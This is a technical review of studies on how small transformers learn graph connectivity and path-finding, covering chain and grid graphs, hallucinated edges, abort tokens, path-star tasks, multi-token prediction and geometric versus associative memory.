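Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers solely to decide whether a path leads from one node of a fixed graph to another. The model receives the two nodes and outputs Y or N, with no intermediate output. They trained on nearly all pairs and tested on a few dozen connected pairs at least two edges apart, the same pairs in reverse, and pairs with no path in either direction.

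Their first type of graph is a grid in which edges run only upwards along each dimension. Each node has a list of coordinates, and u can reach v exactly when no coordinate of v is smaller than the matching coordinate of u. In two dimensions, (1, 2) can reach (3, 2) but not (3, 1). A network that learns the coordinates can answer any question by comparing them, without following a path. On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, the networks reached near-perfect test accuracy, and larger networks did better.

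The second type consists of separate chains. With ten chains and 100 nodes, the networks fitted the training pairs, but test accuracy stayed at about 80% and test loss kept rising. Larger networks had higher test loss.

Roy and Saparov suggest that chains are harder because no simple set of coordinates describes them. They are right that one coordinate is not enough, since any two numbers can be put in order, while nodes on different chains have no path either way. But two coordinates are enough for any number of chains. For P→Q→R and X→Y→Z, we can use:

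| Node | P | Q | R | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second coordinate | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both coordinates increase along each chain. Between nodes on different chains, one coordinate always increases while the other decreases, which correctly indicates that no path connects them. A set of separate chains is therefore a two-dimensional grid graph under the paper's definition.

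The split offers another explanation. Roy and Saparov describe holding out 40 connected pairs from every graph, whatever its size (their pseudocode would hold out 20). Short chains have few such pairs to begin with, so the test removes a much larger share of the evidence:

| Graph | Connected pairs at least two edges apart | Share held out, if 40 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 2,745 | 1.5% | Near 100% |
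| Ten chains, 50 nodes | 60 | 67% | About 60% |
| Ten chains, 100 nodes | 360 | 11% | About 80% |
| Ten chains, 200 nodes | 1,710 | 2.3% | Near 100% |
| Ten chains, 400 nodes | 7,410 | 0.5% | Near 100% |

The networks did well on chains once the held-out share was small. Results for different numbers of chains fit the same pattern. With 100 nodes, accuracy was close to 100% for one or five chains and fell for ten or more, where each chain is shorter. The lower scores are weaker than they appear, because connected pairs make up at most a third of the test set for these chains, so always answering N would score at least 67%.

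The held-out share may not explain the whole difference. Chains also have far fewer connected pairs in training, and grids of higher dimension were harder. At 100 nodes, accuracy was much lower in five dimensions than in one. Using a larger model hardly helped, but increasing the graph to 400 nodes did. Holding out the same percentage of pairs from every graph would show how much of the difference comes from the graph's shape.

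These results are compatible with ALPINE because the training data are so different. Suppose the pair (P, S) is held out from a long chain. Roy and Saparov's network still learns how P and S each relate to nearly every other node, including which nodes they cannot reach. It can use those answers to put P and S in the right order. An ALPINE network trains only on paths, with no explicit statement that a node can't reach a target.

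### When further training invents edges

Khona and colleagues' networks learned early to avoid edges that don't exist. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, found that a network can start producing such edges again after it has almost mastered the task. They trained six-layer transformers on graphs of 1,000 nodes divided into communities, with many edges within communities and few between them. The data were shortest paths, 90% for training and 10% for testing. They removed any test path that appeared within a training path.

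This split is weaker than holding out pairs, because training may contain another shortest path between the same two nodes. The measure of accuracy is also narrower than ALPINE's, since a path counts as correct if every edge in it exists. The averages over three seeds were:

| Communities | Edge probability within communities | Edge probability between communities | Epoch 1 | Epoch 7 | Epoch 49 |
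|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 89.8% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 90.4% | 97.9% | 88.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 95.2% | 95.9% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 96.2% | 97.0% | 83.1% |

The decline was small with ten communities and largest with 100. One of the two results for 50 communities is uncertain because its final accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across seeds.

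In the graph that Dai and colleagues examined closely, the most common error was jumping to a node three steps away, and it made up a growing share of errors as training continued. They call this path compression. The jumps tended to skip nodes with few outgoing edges, especially those that connect communities, and to land on nodes with many. Networks with more layers showed the same decline, as did two other transformer designs.

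Dai and colleagues explain the jumps with a model in which the network mixes up "one step away" with "often appears soon afterwards". Let T(x, y) be the probability of moving from x to y in one random step, and T²(x, y) the probability of getting there in two. The model assumes that the network predicts

P(y | x) = λ₁T(x, y) + λ₂T²(x, y)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights it gives to one-step and two-step connections. In the five-edge graph, B leads only to C and C only to D, so both T(B, C) and T²(B, D) equal 1. The network will prefer the invented edge B→D as soon as λ₂ exceeds λ₁. If C had four outgoing edges, λ₂ would have to be more than four times λ₁. This matches the finding that networks tend to skip nodes with few exits.

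However, the model leaves out the target and does not explain why λ₂ would grow late in training. Dai and colleagues describe the decline as overfitting. They used only one weight decay setting, 0.1, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a higher or lower value would have prevented the decline.

They also tried to repair networks trained on half the paths of a ten-community graph. Reinforcement learning that rewarded real edges raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on more paths raised it by at most about 20, and accuracy sometimes collapsed when fine-tuning began from a late checkpoint. The reward indicates which edges exist, so the recovery doesn't show that the networks had kept the correct edges.

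In a related experiment, Dai and colleagues put part of a ten-node graph in the prompt and asked for a path that used only the listed edges. Early in training, the networks often used edges that existed in the full graph but not in the prompt. They later learned to use only the listed edges, but not when the training set was cut to 0.1% of the available examples. Stored edges can therefore interfere with an in-context task if all the prompts come from one underlying graph.

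### Teaching a network to abort

A network that uses a non-existent edge normally continues the path without flagging the error. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added examples of such mistakes to ALPINE's task. Each example contains a valid start of a path, one step along a non-existent edge, and a special abort token. Only the abort token counts towards the loss, so the network learns to flag the bad step without learning to produce it. These examples made up half of the training sequences.

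Checking a step turns out to need a different computation from choosing one. Suppose the network had to judge a step from p to i by adding a score for p to a score for i, f(p) + g(i). In the five-edge graph, A→F and B→C are edges, but A→C and B→F are not. Yet

[f(A) + g(F)] + [f(B) + g(C)] = [f(A) + g(C)] + [f(B) + g(F)]

The two real edges have the same total score as the two false ones, so no threshold can separate them. This problem does not arise when the network chooses a next node, because M(i, k) has a separate entry for every pair of nodes. But the abort token is a single candidate, and its score must depend on the combination of the previous and current nodes.

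Feng and colleagues prove that one layer can do both jobs if it has two attention heads and a wide enough feed-forward layer. One head retrieves the target's reachable nodes, and the other retrieves the previous node's neighbours. The feed-forward layer then checks whether the current node is among those neighbours.

Trained networks depended on the same information. One-layer networks for 300-node graphs aborted after a false step with an average probability of 98.7% when the target was still reachable from the current node. Blocking both heads' attention to the previous node reduced this probability to 0.8%. Replacing the previous node with one that made the steps valid reduced it to 0.1%, and removing the feed-forward layer's output reduced it to almost zero.

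The abort token did not improve the first attempt. With vectors of 120 numbers, the share of valid paths on 500-node graphs fell by about 11 percentage points, and with vectors of 384 numbers it fell by at most 2.8. The benefit came from a program that discarded an aborted attempt and restarted from the original question, up to 100 times. The program also rejected paths that ended at the wrong node, for networks with and without abort training. With vectors of 384 numbers, networks with abort training then returned valid paths for 98.9–99.7% of questions across the graph sizes, compared with 95.0–98.3% for those without it. The networks with abort training needed 1.03 to 1.09 attempts per question on average.

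Restarting can help a network find paths even if it never learned which nodes are reachable. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability π, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. A network that guesses evenly between B and F for the pair (A, D) would find the path within five attempts about 97% of the time, provided the program recognises each failure. The higher scores therefore show that the network can detect errors, but not that it has inferred that B leads to D.

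### Late learning without grokking

None of these studies reports grokking. Khona and colleagues saw planning improve after networks had learned to avoid false edges, but the improvement began at about step 200, and they do not describe a long period of perfect training accuracy before it. ALPINE and the abort study report accuracy on their random graphs at the end of training, which can't show whether generalisation was delayed. Dai and colleagues saw the opposite of grokking, with accuracy on unseen paths high early in training and falling later.

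The runs on short chains most resemble the phase before grokking, because the networks fitted their training pairs while test loss rose. Roy and Saparov trained these networks for 5,000 to 15,000 epochs and saw no late recovery. Longer training might still have produced one, as it did in Power and colleagues' division run.

The format of the path task makes a delay less likely for easy pairs. Every training path shows the network which node comes next at each step, and the same entry M(i, k) is useful for every target reached through the edge from i to k. A network that fits many paths has therefore learned most of what it needs for pairs of degree 0 or 1. In the two-hop task, by contrast, the network had to build a second lookup without ever outputting the bridge entity.

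Grokking would matter most for degree-2 pairs. A circuit that derived reachability from edges could be more compact than one that stored every reachable pair. With the edge probability of 0.1 that Feng and colleagues used, a 100-node graph has about 495 edges but up to 4,950 reachable pairs. Weight decay might then favour the circuit that derives reachability, by Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument, if the network has enough layers to run it. ALPINE's simplified model has no such circuit. With the first training set for the five-edge graph, longer training lowers both V(D, B) and V(D, F), while weight decay pulls both back towards zero, and neither effect depends on whether a route to D exists. The outcome for a six-layer network is unknown, and testing it would require tracking degree-2 accuracy over much longer runs at several strengths of weight decay.

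## Path-star graphs given in the prompt

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built an in-context task from path-star graphs, which consist of several equally long paths from one centre. Each prompt describes a new graph and names the last node of one path as the goal. The network has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step involves a choice, because every node after the centre has at most one outgoing edge.

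Transformers trained in the usual way chose a path at random, so with five paths they were right about 20% of the time. The task looks easy, though, because exactly one edge leads into each node except the centre. A network could start at the goal, follow the edges backwards, and then write the result in reverse order.

### How copying uses up the training signal

Suppose the paths S→A→B→C and S→D→E→F leave the centre S. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the centre and the goal: "E F, S A, B C, D E, A B, S D / S C". The correct answer is S A B C. In next-token prediction, the network sees the true path so far whenever it predicts a node:

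| Node to predict | True path so far | Edges leaving the last node | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | S | S→A, S→D | Find out which path ends at C |
| B | S A | A→B | Copy the node listed after A |
| C | S A B | B→C | Copy the node listed after B |

For the last two rows, the network only has to find the edge that starts at the previous node and output the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

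Without the shortcut, B and C could help the network learn to trace the path backwards, because B is one step back from the goal and A is two. Once the network copies perfectly, however, the loss and gradient from B and C are close to zero, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the first choice. With d paths, a network that gives each path equal probability has a loss of ln d on that choice, or 1.61 for five paths.

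The first choice gives a poor training signal because the network gets it right only if every backward step is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan formalise this by supposing that the network must combine l operations, each from a set of c candidates, and that one wrong operation makes the answer arbitrary. The network must then search cˡ combinations, which is 10,000 for ten candidates and four steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that all the steps in this task are the same operation, so a network predisposed to repeat one operation would have only ten possibilities to try.

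### Tests that isolate the cause

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on 200,000 graphs for each combination of path number and length, with node names drawn from 100 possibilities. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. They trained two networks from scratch, a Mamba network and a 12-layer transformer with vectors of 384 numbers, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer with 36 layers. All three networks scored 19–20% on graphs with five paths of five nodes each, counting the centre.

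To check for the shortcut, they gave each trained network a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as if it were the correct first step. On graphs with five paths, the networks followed that neighbour's path to the end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The low scores therefore came from the first choice, not from errors that built up along the path.

Three changes to the training then separated possible causes. In the first, the network had to predict only the first node, so there was nothing to copy. In the second, it wrote the path backwards from the goal. In the third, called teacherless training, the researchers replaced the true path in the input with dummy tokens, and the network had to predict every node from the prompt alone. The table gives accuracy for GPT-2 Large:

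| Paths × nodes per path | Ordinary training | First node only | Reversed path | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 × 20 | 49.2% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 × 5 | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 × 5 | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 × 5 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

The reversed-path results show that the network can read the graph and follow its edges. The first-node test shows that the first choice is hard to learn even on its own. Copying removes the help that the later nodes could have given. The teacherless results support this, because the same network learned the first choice when it could not copy, and its accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal.

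Teacherless training was much less reliable for small networks. The 12-layer transformer succeeded only on graphs with two paths of five nodes, and Mamba never succeeded. In most failed cases, the networks could not even fit the training data.

### What the order of the edges changes

If the first choice is hard even without copying, something else about the task must cause the difficulty. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) looked for the cause in the prompt. The experiments used six-layer transformers, two million graphs with five-node paths, and 11 random seeds per setting. With the edges in random order, no run solved the original task or learned the first node alone.

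Frydenlund then kept each path's edges together and in order, and shuffled only the order of the paths. All 11 runs succeeded with two paths, but 36% did with three and 9% with four or five. When the question also came before the graph, every run succeeded. A decoder-only transformer masks later tokens, so a question after the graph can't influence how the model processes the edges. But moving the question to the front did not help when the edges were in random order.

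These successes are weak evidence of path-finding. If a path's edges are in order, its first node always appears the same number of tokens before its last. A network can find the goal in the list and copy the node that many tokens before it, without following any edges. The experiments do show that random edge order causes much of the difficulty. Frydenlund also wrote solutions in RASP, a programming language for computations that transformers can perform, so the architecture can represent a solution, and the difficulty is in learning it.

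### Parity inside a path-star graph

In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) give a more formal reason why the first choice is hard to learn. They prove that a network that can make this choice can also compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Gradient-based training is known to be poor at learning parity over many bits.

Their construction turns a string of bits into a graph with two paths. The nodes form an upper row U1, U2, U3, U4 and a lower row L1, L2, L3, L4, and the centre has edges to U1 and L1. Each bit determines the two edges between one pair of neighbouring columns. For a 0, both edges stay in their rows, and for a 1, both cross to the other row. The goal is always U4.

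For the bits 1, 0, 1, the path to the goal is U1→L2→L3→U4. It switches rows twice, so it starts and ends in the upper row. If we change the last bit to 0, the path becomes L1→U2→U3→U4, which switches rows once. The correct first node is therefore U1 when the number of ones is even and L1 when it is odd.

In a parity task, changing any single bit changes the answer, and knowing all the bits but one doesn't help to guess it. Similarly, a network that has learned to trace part of the path may do no better on the first choice than one that has learned nothing. This is consistent with a long plateau at chance, since training provides little signal about which partial computations are useful.

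The theorem shows that a solution to one problem provides a solution to the other, but not that gradient descent takes equally long on both, so it has limited implications for longer training. It is also a conjecture that parity requires exponentially many examples and computations. A path of five nodes encodes only three bits, so a network could store all eight answers, while a path of 20 nodes encodes 18 bits, or 262,144 combinations. This exponential growth may explain failures on long paths, but on short ones the difficulty must come largely from finding the relevant edges in a shuffled list of unfamiliar names.

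The theorem also does not rule out eventual success. It applies to a network that can already copy but still has to learn the first choice. It does not cover weight decay or a network that has memorised its training graphs.

### Plateaus, memorisation and grokking

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) recorded what happens during training when the network has to predict only the first node. Their main small transformer had eight layers, one attention head and 1.6 million weights. They trained it on 100,000 graphs for up to 500 epochs, or about 49,000 steps.

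When each path had four nodes, counting the centre, the network first learned to name any neighbour of the centre. Accuracy on unseen graphs rose to 1/d and stayed there for a while, then jumped to almost 100%. This happened with two to five paths. With five-node paths, accuracy on unseen graphs stayed at chance, and networks with more layers, more heads or longer vectors did no better. The shortest paths that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested also had five nodes, so the two studies' results agree where they overlap.

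In the failed runs on five-node paths, the network was memorising particular graphs, so training loss kept falling while validation loss, the loss on unseen graphs, began to rise. With ten paths, the network did not even learn to name a neighbour reliably, and it scored below chance.

A network can also stay at chance without memorising. Frydenlund found this by including the same graph twice in training, with different goals. With three to five paths and the edges in random order, none of the runs learned the task, but none of them overfitted either. Without the paired examples, all of them had overfitted. These outcomes look alike in a plot of test accuracy alone, but they differ from each other and from grokking:

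| Outcome | Training accuracy | Accuracy on unseen graphs | Loss on unseen graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau, then abrupt rise | At chance until the rise | At chance, then near 100% | Falls sharply at the rise |
| Permanent plateau | At chance | At chance | Stays level |
| Memorisation | Rises above chance | At chance | Rises |
| Grokking | Reaches its ceiling early | Rises much later | Falls late |

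The abrupt rise on four-node paths is not grokking, because the network has not yet fitted its training data when it learns the rule. Until then it picks neighbours at random and does no better on its training graphs than on new ones. A permanent plateau differs from grokking for the same reason, and longer training could at most turn it into a late abrupt rise. Only memorisation resembles the phase before grokking. It is unclear from these runs whether grokking would have followed, because Xu and colleagues used no weight decay and their runs were far shorter than the million-step division run that grokked without it.

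Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for grokking. Their networks fitted the training graphs perfectly, and they trained those that needed less compute for up to 500 epochs without seeing test accuracy rise. But with a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.01, a weight with no gradient would halve only every 139,000 steps. The 500 epochs cover 100 million examples, which amounts to ten half-lives, about what the two-hop network of Wang, Yue and colleagues needed to grok, only if each batch holds 72 examples or fewer. Hu and colleagues provide a stronger test, with ten times the weight decay and 100 epochs on 8 million graphs, and ordinary training still did no better than chance.

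There is also a reason to doubt that longer training would be enough. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, the general circuit grew gradually after memorisation, as training strengthened a rule that already partly worked. If a partly learned backward trace doesn't improve the first choice, neither the loss nor weight decay will push the network to complete it. The general circuit may then never start to form, even if it would need smaller weights than memorising 200,000 answers.

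Xu and colleagues' other experiments support the view that the solution is hard to find rather than hard to carry out. They trained the small network to write the backward path before its answer, then removed the written steps one by one. On graphs with two paths, the network eventually handled seven-node paths with no written steps, but with three or more paths per graph, the method failed even on five-node paths. A fine-tuned language model, Qwen3-32B, learned nothing when trained directly on seven-node paths, but after training on six-node paths, it performed above chance on paths of up to nine nodes.

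### Predicting several nodes at once

If the first choice is hard because copying has used up the other training signals, a different objective could restore them. In multi-token prediction, the network has k output layers, or heads, and head m predicts the token m places ahead:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here T is the length of the sequence, and k = 1 gives ordinary next-token prediction. The network still receives the true path so far, unlike in teacherless training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks of 16 million weights on graphs with two five-node paths. At test time they used only the first head, so the networks wrote one node at a time. Networks with two heads reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while those trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% for every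 amount of data tested.

The second head may help because it gives the network a shorter backward trace to learn. Call the nodes after the centre v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄, where v₄ is the goal. To make the first choice, the network has to trace back three steps, from v₄ to v₁. The second head has to predict v₂ at the same moment, which takes only two steps. It can't copy v₂ from the edge that leaves v₁, because the network has not yet been given v₁ as the first step. Xu and colleagues' small transformer could learn a two-step trace from the first choice alone, but not a three-step one. The two studies used different networks and data, so this comparison only suggests an explanation.

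Huang and colleagues analyse a simpler case in detail, with two paths of three nodes and a two-layer transformer. Here the second token ahead is the goal, and the head that predicts it reads directly from the first layer. That head's loss therefore trains the first layer to attend to the goal, whatever the second layer has learned. Once it does, the second layer learns to find the edge that ends at the goal and output the node at its start. They call this reverse reasoning. With ordinary training, the loss reaches the first layer only through the second, so neither layer gets a clear training signal until the other works.

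The proof covers only one backward step, and the evidence for longer paths is experimental. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer trained on five paths of five nodes. They also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node and the copying shortcut is unavailable. On these trees, ordinary training improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so its benefit goes beyond blocking the shortcut.

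Hu and colleagues changed the objective in another way. Their network reads the beginning and end of a sequence separately, and learns to predict both the next token after the beginning and the previous token before the end. It solved all three kinds of graph they tried, including one with two paths of 20 nodes. Without the previous-token objective, accuracy fell to chance.

### Training on the graph description as well

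All these remedies change the objective or the architecture. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, found that ordinary next-token prediction can succeed if the loss covers the whole sequence, including the edge list. Bachmann and Nagarajan had computed the loss only on the path, as had Frydenlund, who reasoned that a random graph is unpredictable.

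In one study, researchers trained 12-layer transformers on up to 50 million graphs without repeating any. The networks exceeded 95% accuracy in most settings when the loss covered the full sequence. When it covered only the path, they failed to converge after training on the same number of graphs, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

The reason is still unclear. One possibility is that the edge list is less random than it looks. Each intermediate node appears exactly twice, once at the end of one edge and once at the start of another. To predict the list well, a network has to track which nodes have appeared and in which role, and this may give it some of the connections it needs to trace a path. Trainin and colleagues say only that modelling the graph seems to matter, and call for further study.

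Their accuracy curves had two jumps with a long plateau between them. They interpret the first jump as learning to follow single edges and the second as learning to combine them. The delay is again a plateau and not grokking, because no graph appeared twice. Weight decay can't have had much effect, because at their settings a weight with no gradient would halve about every 77,000 steps, and the longest runs took about 49,000.

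Even with this loss, the task required a lot of data. One network trained on graphs with two paths of ten nodes had not converged after 50 million graphs. The diffusion models in the title, which can fill in the nodes of a path in any order, needed far fewer examples because they worked backwards from the goal. When the networks had to give only the first node, both types needed similar amounts of data.

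### What remains of the original claim

Bachmann and Nagarajan's proposed mechanism has held up better than their conclusion that next-token prediction during training is to blame. In Trainin and colleagues' successful runs, the network still received the true path so far and could still copy from it. The network can therefore learn the first choice despite the shortcut, as long as some other part of the loss teaches it about the graph. Trainin and colleagues also cite Frydenlund's 2025 paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, as further evidence that ordinary autoregressive networks can solve the task.

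The original failure is still easy to reproduce under narrower conditions. In several independent studies, small transformers trained from scratch on next-token prediction stayed at chance when the edges were in random order, the paths had at least five nodes and only the path counted towards the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same problem affects other tasks that require planning ahead, such as writing a story whose ending depends on an earlier secret, but they did not test this. The failure does not occur in every path-star task, since networks can learn the first choice when one fixed graph is stored in their weights.

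## Path-star graphs stored in the weights

Transformers can learn to choose the right path in a path-star graph that never changes, even if they guess at random when the graph is in the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on a single path-star graph with thousands of paths and tested them on paths whose edges the networks had seen only one at a time. The best networks reached 100% accuracy.

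### One graph with thousands of paths

The training data mixes edge examples with path examples. Edge examples are pairs of adjacent nodes, given in both orders. In a path example, the prompt is the last node of a path and the answer is the whole path from the centre. For the path S→A→B→C, the prompt is C and the answer is S A B C. A few pause tokens follow the prompt. They carry no information but give the network extra positions to compute in, and they sped up learning. The test uses the 25% of end nodes that have no path examples in the training data.

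The three main graphs had these dimensions, with node counts that follow from the definition in the paper's appendix:

| Paths | Nodes per path, counting the centre | Nodes in the graph | Steps back from the end to the first node | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 20,001 | 3 | 384 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 50,001 | 4 | 384 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 90,001 | 8 | 784 |

The paper gives its largest graph size as 50,000 nodes, which matches the graph with six-node paths. It reports accuracy of up to 100% on held-out paths and calls the lower results "highly non-trivial". Picking at random among 10,000 paths would be right 0.01% of the time, so that phrase could describe a wide range of accuracies. The transformers had 12 layers, and Mamba networks of similar size also succeeded.

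Noroozizadeh and colleagues then removed every node after the first from the path loss, so that the network learned only which way to leave the centre. It still reached up to 100% on unseen paths. The later nodes don't seem to explain the network's success on the full task either, because there it learned the nodes in no particular order. If the later nodes had taught it to trace backwards, it should have learned those nearest the end first, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's teacherless networks did.

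### What disjoint paths rule out

Khona and colleagues' networks also found new routes in a stored graph, but with more help from their training data. The training paths overlapped the test paths, included every intermediate node, and varied in length, so short paths could prepare the network for long ones. The path-star runs that trained only the first node had none of these advantages.

The ALPINE theory predicts failure here, because no path example ends at a held-out end node, which leaves the target without any observed nodes.

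Results on a harder graph give some idea of how much overlap between training and test paths helps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues made each path branch in two at every node after the centre, which turns the paths into trees. One test set used whole trees that appeared in no path example. The other used only some of the end nodes in each tree, so a test path could begin with the same nodes as a training path. Accuracy was above chance on both, but the test set without overlap was much harder.

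They suspect that ALPINE's networks failed on unobserved pairs because they trained only on paths and not separately on edges. But ALPINE's data includes edges as one-step paths, such as A B A B, so a lack of edges can't be the whole difference. ALPINE also used other kinds of graph, smaller vectors and no reversed edges, and neither study tested these differences one at a time.

### A lookup table or a map

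Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the success by how the network stores the graph. Let f(u)[v] be the network's score for node v as the next token after node u. In associative memory, each node has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a separate matrix W holds the edges:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(x)Φ(y)ᵀ over all edges (x, y)

The vectors are nearly at right angles, so Φ(u)ᵀΦ(x) is close to zero unless x is u. Only the edges that leave u contribute to the score, so only u's neighbours score highly. This works like a lookup table. To get from C to A, the network has to look up B and then A. In the graph with ten-node paths, it needs eight lookups in sequence, and when training covers only the first node, the loss doesn't show whether the first seven were right.

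In geometric memory, the simplest form has no table:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

For neighbours to score highly, their vectors must point in similar directions. If B neighbours both A and C, its vector has to resemble both of theirs, so the vectors for A and C come to resemble each other, although A and C never appear together in an edge example. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare this to an atlas, in which each country is placed near the countries it borders.

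If the graph has only the paths S→A→B→C and S→D→E→F, one number per node is enough:

| Node | C | B | A | S | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

Given C, the network has to choose between A and D, the two neighbours of the centre. The product of the values for C and A is 0.42, and the product for C and D is −0.42, so the network chooses A. It does not need to go through B, and a longer path would not add steps. With 10,000 paths, each vector needs more numbers, but the task is still a single comparison between the end node and the centre's neighbours.

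This also explains why the same network fails when the graph is in the prompt. A node in a stored graph keeps the same place in the graph throughout training, so its vector can gradually come to reflect that place. This can't happen when node names are reassigned for every prompt, because each token's place in the graph keeps changing.

As predicted, in the networks trained on large graphs, the vector for an end node was closer to the vector for the first node of its own path than to those for the first nodes of other paths. When the researchers froze the token vectors at their random starting values, the network failed the path task even after 50,000 epochs. They call this preliminary evidence that a network struggles to learn long chains of lookups. It doesn't show that networks can't learn such chains, and the two-hop network of Wang, Yue and colleagues eventually learned a chain of two.

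### Path questions and limited capacity

Both kinds of memory fit the edges, so something else must make training favour the geometric one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several familiar explanations and concluded that none is sufficient.

The arrangement of vectors by path does not seem to require path examples, because networks trained only on edges developed a similar one, both on the large path-star graph and on graphs of about 15 nodes. When the researchers fine-tuned an edge-trained network on path questions, it briefly reached high accuracy on held-out paths before its accuracy fell sharply. Ootani's results show that peak accuracy can overstate what a network has learned, but luck is unlikely to explain this peak. With 10,000 paths, the test has about 2,500 questions, and a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

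A lack of room for a lookup table also seems an unlikely explanation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite a theoretical result that one layer can store roughly as many associations as the square of the vector size. For vectors of 384 numbers, that is about 147,000, more than the 100,000 edge examples from the 50,000-node graph. They tested this directly on small graphs by freezing the token vectors and training a single matrix between them, and the networks still fitted every edge. For the large graphs, the claim rests on the calculation.

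### Weight decay and the size of the initial weights

Weight decay and dropout might also discourage a lookup table, since both restrict what a network can store. To test this, the researchers used a ring of 15 nodes and a small network with vectors of 512 numbers and one matrix between the input and output vectors. They trained each version on edges for 10,000 steps:

| Initial spread of the vectors | Learning rate | Weight decay | Dropout | Result |
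|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | Geometric |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | Geometric, but weaker |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | Associative |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0 | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.4 | More geometric |

To classify the first and third runs, the researchers kept only the part of the matrix that rescales the main directions of the vectors and removed the part that mixes them. They then computed the smallest gap between a neighbour's score and a non-neighbour's. The gap was 7.87 in the first run, so the vectors alone identified every neighbour. In the third run it was −0.75, meaning that at least one non-neighbour scored higher than a neighbour.

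Therefore, neither weight decay nor dropout is necessary for a geometry. Weight decay made a large difference when the initial weights were large, as in Liu and colleagues' teacher-student experiment. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 10, a weight with no gradient halves every 693 steps, so weight decay alone would reduce the spread of the weights from 1 to 0.02 in about 3,900 steps. Strong weight decay may simply shrink the weights, partway through training, to the small values that the other runs started with.

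*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reaches the same general conclusion, that small initial weights and strong weight decay favour simple, rule-like solutions over stored answers. The ring results show an effect in the same direction, although it isn't obvious that a map of the ring is simpler than a list of its edges.

The ring is less informative about the large path-star runs, which used a weight decay of 0.01 and no dropout. At their peak learning rate of 0.00005, a weight with no gradient would halve every 1.4 million steps. Accuracy rose after a couple of thousand epochs, which is between 0.15 and 2.4 half-lives, depending on the batch size, if each epoch covers every example in the 50,000-node graph once. Weight decay may therefore have had almost no effect in some runs and a noticeable one in others.

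### Speed and description length

Gradient descent can learn a lookup table very quickly. Suppose W starts at zero, the vectors are fixed, and the loss is minus the sum of the scores of all the real edges. The gradient with respect to W is then minus the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over the edges, so one step of gradient descent writes the whole table into W. With cross-entropy loss and vectors of 512 numbers, learning the table took two steps on the small graphs, while learning a geometry took about 100 to 200.

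However, these figures come from separate runs, with frozen vectors for the table and trainable vectors for the geometry. They show that the table is easy to find when nothing else can change, but not that one network learned the table and then replaced it. The table was also no longer faster to learn in narrower networks, taking roughly 500 steps on the small path-star and grid graphs with vectors of 32 numbers. The large graphs have many more nodes than each vector has numbers, so the two-step result may not apply to them.

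The remaining explanation is that a geometry is a shorter description of the data. For a graph with |V| nodes and |E| edges, the two kinds of storage need approximately

lookup table: |E| log₂|V| bits

geometry: |V| · m · log₂Δ bits

where m is the number of entries per vector and Δ is the number of distinct values that each entry must be able to take. A path-star graph has one edge fewer than it has nodes. With 10,000 paths of six nodes, the table needs about 16 bits per node, or twice that to store both directions of each edge. The most compact geometry that Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider needs about 34.

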